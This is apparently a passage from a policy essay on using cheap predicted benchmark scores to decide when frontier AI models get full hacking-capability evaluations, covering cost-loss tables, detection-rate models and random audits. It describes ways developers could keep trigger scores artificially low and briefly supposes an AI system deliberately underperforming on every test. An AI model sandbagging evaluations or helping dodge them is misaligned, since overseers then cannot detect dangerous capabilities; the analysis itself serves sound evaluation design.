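The last row allows for sudden jumps, which a bell curve makes almost impossible. A model with a predicted score of 0.50 is nearly four spreads below the threshold, so the bell curve alone gives it about a 0.01% chance of crossing. Adding rare jumps raises that chance to about 0.5%. If one release in 100 could jump past the threshold from any starting point, every model would have at least a 1% chance of crossing, and no cheap score could justify skipping a full test.

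The spread of 0.08 is doubtful here because it comes from ordinary benchmarks, not hacking tests. Some of the backtests covered only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer periods. Their Cybench forecast was then 0.16 too low. If the spread were 0.08, scores would exceed the forecast by that much or more only about 2% of the time. One miss cannot establish the true spread, but a spread of 0.16 would put the cutoff at 0.39. The same forecast put even lightly elicited agents at 0.55 by January 2026, so every leading model would have needed a full evaluation.

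Returning to a spread of 0.08, the next table shows what the developer gains or loses by skipping the evaluation.

| Predicted score | Chance of crossing | Expected loss from skipping | Average saving from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01% | $9,000 | $491,000 |
| 0.55 | 0.09% | $89,000 | $411,000 |
| 0.59 | 0.43% | $433,000 | $67,000 |
| 0.60 | 0.62% | $621,000 | −$121,000 |
| 0.66 | 4.0% | $4.0 million | −$3.5 million |
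| 0.70 | 10.6% | $10.6 million | −$10.1 million |

At a score of 0.55, skipping the full evaluation saves most of its price, but at 0.60 skipping loses money. A single update can easily raise a model's score by that much. Skipping can never save more than $500,000, while the expected loss keeps rising with the score. The rule therefore saves money mainly on models well behind the frontier, which few people would have worried about anyway.

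### False alarms, misses and the difference between ranking and clearing

If a developer tested 100 models with a predicted score of 0.66, about four would have crossed the threshold and 96 would be false alarms. The tests would cost $50 million and avert about $400 million in losses. Testing can be worthwhile even with this many false alarms when one miss costs as much as 200 evaluations.

The C/L rule minimises the average loss, but a developer may care more about avoiding a disaster. Stephenson simulated months of 30 daily forecasts, with one dangerous day a month on average and a C of one tenth of L. The average loss was lowest when forecasters gave false alarms on 8% of safe days, but losses in the worst months were lowest when they gave false alarms on 23%. By the same reasoning, a developer that fears a disaster should set its threshold for testing below C/L.

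Mayes and Livezey (2006), in *Value of climate forecasts in simple decision-making process*, warn that the cost-loss model depends on a user applying it perfectly over a large number of cases, often more than the user will ever have. A company that releases a handful of leading models a year has too few cases to count on its average savings to cover the loss from a miss.

A score may be good enough to rank models for testing but not to clear them. Suppose a new way of training on code makes every predicted hacking score 0.10 too low. The order of the models stays the same, so a team with time for three full evaluations would still choose the right three. But a model with a predicted score of 0.55 would have a 3% chance of having crossed, not 0.09%, and the rule would wrongly clear it. *Calibration*, a paper on medical prediction, describes the same problem in algorithms, which can separate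 high-risk from low-risk patients well and still overestimate every patient's risk.

A proxy that closely tracks a full evaluation can still lead to costly choices, as a study of retail planning shows. *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026) compared a cheap proxy with a full evaluation of each option. Their rank correlation was 0.949, and the proxy's choice cost no more than the best one in 79.5% of cases. In the remaining cases, the 90th percentile of the extra cost was 14.1 in one dataset and 41,569 in the other. The study concludes that cheap checks can set priorities for review but cannot replace independent confirmation.

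### Once developers know which score counts

The residuals in the example come from models whose developers had no reason to keep the score down, but developers would have a reason if the score triggered full testing. Suppose a developer lowers a model's predicted score from 0.64 to 0.59 without changing its hacking skill. The rule would clear the model because its chance of crossing the threshold would appear to be 0.4%, when it was really 2.3%.

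A developer could do this by running the model with little reasoning effort, leaving out a benchmark the model does very well on, or submitting the lowest-scoring of several variants. If full testing is triggered by a rise over the previous model's score, the developer could spread one large improvement over several small releases.

Chat ratings are somewhat protected against this because a low rating is bad for business. But a developer can still delay listing a model or never list it, and even if the model is listed, gains in skills that voters seldom test would not trigger full testing.

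Easily measured triggers can still be useful despite these problems. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines ways to get around legal thresholds for training compute, but accepts that they are an easy, if imperfect, way to pick out models for more attention. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using training compute only as an initial filter because it is a very imperfect proxy for risk.

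Outside auditors might not catch a dishonest developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that audits in other industries have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that fixed criteria can turn into box-ticking. It recommends combining standard evidence with professional judgement. It also says that detecting deception requires giving auditors unusually deep access and giving companies strong reasons not to misrepresent their models.

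### Easier tests that a dangerous model must pass first

A developer can avoid much of the guesswork by using an easier version of the dangerous-capability test to decide when to run the full one. If the full test is an unaided attack on a simulated network, the easier version might supply hints or require only the first few steps. A model that fails with hints should also fail without them. The easier test can also cost less to run, and it distinguishes better between weak models, which would all score close to zero on the full test.

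As with WMDP's knowledge questions, failing such a test is better evidence that a model is safe than passing it is that the model is dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) credits this point to Luca Righetti. An easier test will produce false alarms, which the developer can resolve with the full evaluation, but it should miss few dangerous models.

That depends on several conditions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that any model able to do the dangerous task must also be able to do the easier one. Testers must elicit the model's best performance. The gap between passing the easier test and becoming dangerous must also be large enough for someone to notice in time. The first condition holds almost by definition when the easier test is the same task with hints. It is much less certain when the test measures a separate skill that developers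 only expect to appear earlier. One change in training could improve both skills and make them appear together.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that developers already set warning levels below their real thresholds, at a distance measured in effective compute or in months. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes one such warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a significant increase in its ability to help with cyberattacks but had not reached the company's critical level. In response, Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. No model reached the critical level in the additional tests that it reported.

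A developer could also run a cheap test of each dangerous skill on every model. *PACE* (2026) predicts results on agentic benchmarks from a small selection of ordinary benchmark questions, at about one hundredth of the cost. Suppose a similar shortcut for hacking cost $5,000 and halved the spread to 0.04. The cutoff would rise from 0.59 to 0.70, and a model that still had a predicted score of 0.66 could skip the full evaluation, saving about $470,000 on average. However, the errors may be larger for new models that differ in design or training from those used to calibrate the method, and these models are also the most likely to make a sudden jump in capability.

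### Gaps and delays in testing

Every skipped evaluation leaves a period in which a crossing could go unnoticed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a formal model of such gaps. They place all dangers on a single scale and assume that tests never give false alarms. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is high where there are many good tests. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test has detected. If the detection rate is a constant r, then

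chance of missing the crossing = e^(−r × distance past the threshold)

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. A rate of 0.5 reproduces their result for weak but consistent testing. By the time models reach level 10, the chance that nobody has detected the crossing is e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because evaluators lack the resources to build harders tests, that chance rises to e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. If the rate were 2 up to level 6 and then dropped to 0.1, the chance would be about 9%.

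A trigger that delays full evaluations lowers the detection rate where detection matters. A developer that ran only light tests, with a detection rate of 0.1, would have a 10% chance of detecting the crossing by level 6. With thorough tests, at a rate of 2, the chance would be 86%.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests close to current abilities and tests for more severe dangers. A developer that builds only the first kind will increasingly underestimate danger as models improve, while one that builds only the second will not see the trend leading up to severe danger. They also warn that danger may follow an S-curve as general ability rises. A general score could then climb steadily and give little warning of a steep increase in danger.

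The model's numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues could not work out detection rates from real evaluations, and they expect the model's assumptions to fail in practice. The formula also treats every additional test as an independent chance to detect danger. If an AI system deliberately underperforms on all the tests, or testers use the same poor tools each time, more tests will help less than the formula implies.

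### Fixed dates and random audits

Testing on fixed dates closes some gaps without relying on a score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a policy that requires new tests when a model has "meaningful new capabilities". It prefers regular, frequent testing, because a jump in capabilities may already be too large for the planned safeguards by the time a company notices it. The dates should also account for use inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

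If a developer tests every six months and a crossing can happen at any time, the next test comes three months after the crossing on average. Testing more often shortens that wait but puts more strain on staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that findings can go out of date faster than auditors can revisit them, but that repeated audits disrupt the technical and safety teams. It suggests reviewing the company's structures annually, auditing fast-changing risks more often, and automating monitoring where possible.

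Random audits make it riskier to keep a score artificially low. Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated audits in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*. The simulated company could misreport between audits and never be caught if it knew the dates, but auditors who kept a random schedule secret always detected misreporting eventually.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for partial audits that also works for AI models. Suppose a developer uses its score to clear 20 models, then fully evaluates eight of them at random, and each evaluation has an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model. The chance of catching a particular dangerous model is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%. Over three independent rounds, it rises to 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%. But a model could do a lot of damage before the third round, and an evaluation that missed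 the danger once may miss it again for the same reason.

Random audits also help a developer estimate how often its trigger fails. If it fully evaluates only high-scoring models, it never learns what the cleared ones can do. Each audit of a cleared model adds a residual, which the developer can use to correct the assumed spread of 0.08. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.5% of cleared models have crossed would take about 600 audits without a single crossing. Those audits would cost $300 million and require more models than Arena's whole text leaderboard contains.
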